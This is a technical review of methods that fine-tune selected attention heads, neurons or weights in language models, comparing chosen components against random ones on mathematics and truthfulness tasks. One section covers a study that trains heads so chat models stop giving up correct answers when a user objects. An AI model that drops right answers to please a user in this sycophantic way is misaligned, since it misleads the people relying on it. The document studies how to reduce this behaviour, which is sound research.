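Right and wrong solutions to a problem can share most of their text, so the researchers first look for the token that separates them. They start with the model's greedy solution, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. If that solution is right, they sample others until they get a wrong one, and vice versa.

The simplest choice is the first token at which the two solutions differ, which the paper calls the prefix method. In one example, the solutions first differ where one has a comma and the other a full stop. That difference is harmless, because the model still reaches the right answer if it continues from the full stop.

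The branching method avoids this mistake. It feeds the sampled solution $y_1, y_2, \dots$ back to the model one token at a time, and after each token lets the model complete the solution greedily. Let $f(y_1, \dots, y_k)$ be the final answer the model reaches from the first $k$ tokens. In a wrong solution, $y_k$ is the pivotal token if $f(y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$ is right and $f(y_1, \dots, y_k)$ is wrong. In the example, both solutions note that six girls were absent and continue with "but". The model then reaches a wrong answer if the next word is "no" and the right one if it is "the". The pair gives one training item with the shared text, the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no".

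### Picking heads and neurons

The second step looks for components that favour the desired tokens. It treats the query, key and value parts of each attention head as separate components, along with every feed-forward neuron. Each component gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output $h_i$ becomes $(1 + m_i)h_i$, so a value of 1 doubles the output. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the masks to minimise

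$$-(\ell_{\text{desired}} - \ell_{\text{undesired}}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit. The last term puts a price on each selected component. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, a component stays in the mask only if amplifying it widens the desired token's lead by more than about 0.001 logits on average.

This test identifies components that would help if they were stronger, which may not be the ones the model relies on when it solves a problem. A neuron that makes some common desired words more likely could pass without doing any reasoning.

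In the third step, Prakash and colleagues unfreeze the selected components and train them for up to 50 steps to widen the same lead. Training may change these components in any way, so the doubling is used only to select them. The researchers don't repeat the search after training, so they don't know whether the selected components became stronger.

### The gains, with and without the mask

The test problems come from GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 templates for school mathematics problems and 50 versions of each. These are the results with the branching method:

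| Model | Before | Selected components trained | All components trained | LoRA | Share of components selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |

Training only the selected components raised accuracy by 4.4 to 11.4 percentage points. Training all components on the same pairs changed the results by at most 1.2 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The choice of token mattered more, since the same procedure gained only 2.6 to 4.1 points with the prefix method.

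The training and test problems share templates, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular problems. The comparison with LoRA is also hard to interpret, because the LoRA runs used different data and gave erratic results. In OLMo-2-7B, five of the eight learning rates tried for LoRA lowered accuracy, in one case to 44%.

The shares in the last column make the update look sparser than it was, because a head and a neuron each count as one component. Gemma-2-9B has about 600,000 neurons and 672 query heads, and the mask selected on average 649 of the neurons and 337 of the query heads. In Gemma-2-2B it selected 180 of 208 query heads. The query part of a head in the 9B model has about 85 times as many weights as a neuron. If training updated the whole of each selected part, it changed roughly 7% of the 9B model's weights, although the selected parts were only 0.17% of its components.

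The selection was also unstable in the 9B model. The number of selected neurons averaged 649 with a standard deviation of 449, but accuracy varied by only 1.5 points, so quite different selections evidently worked about equally well.

Restricting the update with a mask is supposed to protect the model's other abilities. With the branching data, the mask made no visible difference. Scores on general-knowledge and truthfulness tests changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points whether training updated only the selected components or all of them. With the prefix data, the mask helped in one case, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on trivia questions without it and 0.4 with it.

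Prakash and colleagues did not train an equal number of randomly chosen components. Their unmasked run shows that the gain did not require selecting components, but not whether a random selection would have done as well.

### Chosen heads and layers against random ones

Three other studies did make the comparison with random components. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) aimed to stop chat models from abandoning right answers when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agreed. They ranked the heads by how much this reduced the model's tendency to begin with an apology, then trained only the top heads.

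In Llama-2-13B-Chat, training the 64 top-ranked heads out of 1,600 raised the share of right answers the model kept to 86.7%, from 18.9%. Training all the weights raised it to 84.1%, and training 64 random heads raised it to an average of 74.1% (five draws, standard deviation 4.7 points). Choosing heads by rank therefore helped, but so did training more of them. The 64 random heads did better than the top 16 (69.0%) and almost as well as the top 32 (76.8%).

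The restricted update also did less harm to other abilities. Llama's score on school mathematics problems rose slightly, from 33.9% to 35.5%, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 25.3%. LoRA applied across the network raised it further, to 37.9%, so the protection may come from limiting the update rather than choosing the right heads. Chen and colleagues don't report this score for random heads. They also selected 64 heads for mathematics and raised the same score to 43.5%, again without a random control.

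*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) changes even less of the model. It first learns a scaling vector for every attention head and selects the heads whose vectors grow largest. It then discards the scaling vectors and learns an offset vector $v$ for each selected head, so that the head's output $z$ becomes $z + v$. All the original weights stay frozen. With 10% of the heads selected in Llama-2-7B, LoFiT learns about 12,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million for LoRA. Its average score was 74.1, and LoRA's was 72.6.

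The researchers compared selected heads with random ones, using 3% of the heads, on three tasks: questions that invite common misconceptions, questions about family relationships, and questions that require reasoning from a made-up fact. The benefit of selecting heads for the task varied. On misconceptions, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% with selected heads and 46.6% with random ones. On family relationships, Llama-2-13B scored slightly lower with selected heads (89.7%) than with random ones (90.7%). Heads selected for the wrong task could also produce lower scores than random heads. On misconceptions, the 13B model scored 54.3% with random heads, but only 49.0% and 51.2% with heads selected for the other two tasks.

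The third study is the arithmetic one, in which edges seemed to change more than nodes. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA rank 32 in the five layers of Pythia-1.4B whose edges had changed most and rank 8 in the other 19. Across nine tasks, this circuit-aware LoRA beat ordinary rank-16 LoRA by an average of 2.46 percentage points, with slightly fewer trainable weights. It also beat a version whose five high-rank layers were chosen at random on every task, by 4.0 points on average and by 10.5 on number sequences.

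The consistency is impressive, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the selected layers usually had a higher learning rate, up to twice that of the other layers, and the paper doesn't give the learning rate for the random layers. Second, the changed edges cluster in the middle or later layers, so five random layers from the same part of the network might have done as well, without any circuit analysis. The method also requires a complete fine-tuning run first, because it selects layers by comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning.

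The table below shows the three comparisons, averaged over each study's tasks and models. The last column gives the gain from updating random components as a share of the gain from updating the chosen ones.

| What the choice controlled | Before | Random | Chosen | Random as share of chosen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which 64 heads to train against sycophancy | 18.9 | 74.1 | 86.7 | 81% |
| Which 3% of heads get an offset | 38.5 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 89% |
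| Which five layers get a higher LoRA rank | 24.3 | 84.8 | 88.7 | 94% |

The last row is the least informative about location, because that method trains every layer regardless of which ones it emphasises. In the other two rows, training was confined to the random heads and still produced most of the improvement.

### Training by deletion

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restrict both where the model can change and how. Their method, Deletion Tuning, either keeps a weight as it is or sets it to zero.

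The method acts on the gate matrix of each feed-forward layer. In the models they used, a neuron's activation is

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the incoming stream, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's rows in two weight matrices. The SiLU function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so $g$ controls how much of the signal gets through. Each gate weight $w$ has a trainable score $s$, and during training the model uses $w\,\sigma(\alpha s)$ in its place. As $\alpha$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the factor $\sigma(\alpha s)$ approaches 1 for positive scores and 0 for negative ones. The final model deletes every weight with a negative score.

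When reinforcement learning on mathematics updated only the important components, models with 7 billion parameters or more did about as well as with full fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.3% to 83.6% on school problems, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.2% to 52.3% across six mathematics tests, compared with 51.9% for full fine-tuning. Smaller models fell short of full fine-tuning. The one-billion-parameter Llama, for example, reached 54.4% instead of 60.5%. In all these runs, the method deleted less than 0.05% of the model's weights.

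The learned choice of weights clearly mattered to some extent. When Lu and colleagues instead deleted the weights that a standard pruning score rates as least important, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the original model's at best. But pruning scores are designed to find weights whose removal does nothing, so this is a weak substitute for deleting random weights. That control would have been easy to run, because the method starts from noisy scores and most of the weights it deletes at first are random, but the pruning test left out that noise.

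Training randomly chosen weights, which could take new values, worked about as well as deletion. In the same study, training a random 0.05% of the weights reached 83.1% in Llama-3-8B and 51.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) introduced this approach and tested it on 20 random sets of 1% of the weights in small Qwen models. The sets barely overlapped (any two had a Jaccard index of about 0.005), yet training nearly any one of them alone matched or beat full RL fine-tuning.

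Their explanation is that each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, and that few directions in weight space affect those probabilities much. They estimate about 44 such directions for one task in a model with 490 million weights. If each direction is spread over many weights, almost any few million weights can together move the model along all 44. Performance collapsed when they trained fewer than about 0.01% of the weights. Location also mattered somewhat, since training only weights in the first or last layer did worse than training the same number spread at random.

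### Why a small update can be a large change

In Llama-3-8B, a share of 0.05% comes to about 3.7 million deleted weights, or an average of eight for each of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Lu and colleagues don't report how the deletions are distributed, but there are enough of them to affect every neuron.

Deleting even one of a neuron's thousands of weights can change the logical condition it responds to. Suppose a hypothetical neuron's gate has a weight of 1 on feature A and −1 on feature B. When both features are present at strength 1, the gate's input is 0 and the neuron is inactive, so it responds to A only when B is absent. If training deletes the −1, the gate's input becomes 1 and its output about 0.73, so the neuron responds to A whether or not B is present.

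The number of weights changed also did not explain how much the models' behaviour changed. On the training task, the Llama models' KL divergence from the original was at most 0.05 after Deletion Tuning, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 after LoRA or random sparse training, even though the sparser of the random versions trained about as many weights as Deletion Tuning deleted. Deletion Tuning also kept accuracy on earlier tasks within one point of the original, while the other methods lowered it by up to 5.4 points.

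Lu and colleagues found that the deletions resemble full fine-tuning geometrically, for example in how many directions each matrix's update spreads over. That may help explain the matching accuracy, but two updates could agree on such measures and still alter different neurons. They also conclude that the model gained new capabilities, because it solved problems that the original had failed in all 128 attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem fails 128 times in a row about half the time, so the original may already have been able to solve some of these problems, though very rarely.

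### Why a good place to train need not be where the ability was

Suppose head A writes one unit of signal for the right answer, a later head B turns each unit into one logit, and a wrong answer leads with 1.5 logits. Training could fix this by doubling either A's output or B's response to it, giving the right answer 2 logits. If the same answer is right on every test prompt, training could also add one logit to it through an unrelated head. All three changes would give the same test score. If training at one location succeeds, that shows only that a change there can affect the output.

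LoFiT's offsets come close to the third option. The offset is the same for every token and every prompt, and the head's output matrix turns it into a fixed vector in the residual stream, regardless of what the head attends to. The choice of head determines the layer at which the vector enters and the directions it can take. A head can therefore be a good place for an offset even if its own computation is unrelated to the task.

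Training can also change how many components a behaviour depends on. For example, safety training with random attention heads switched off made refusal depend on more heads. A list made before training of which components matter may therefore be out of date afterwards.

Of the studies that trained selected components, only the one on sycophancy measured individual heads again after training. Chen and colleagues repeated their patching test on the trained Llama and found that the strongest heads had much less effect on the apology, with one head's effect falling from 3.8% to 0.6%. This drop would be expected if training had weakened the mechanism in the heads it updated. But they don't report the same test for the models in which they trained 64 random heads, where most of the top-ranked heads would have kept their original weights. If those heads also had less effect on the apology, the cause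 would have to be in their inputs or in later layers, and the drop in the trained Llama would no longer be evidence that training had repaired the heads themselves.
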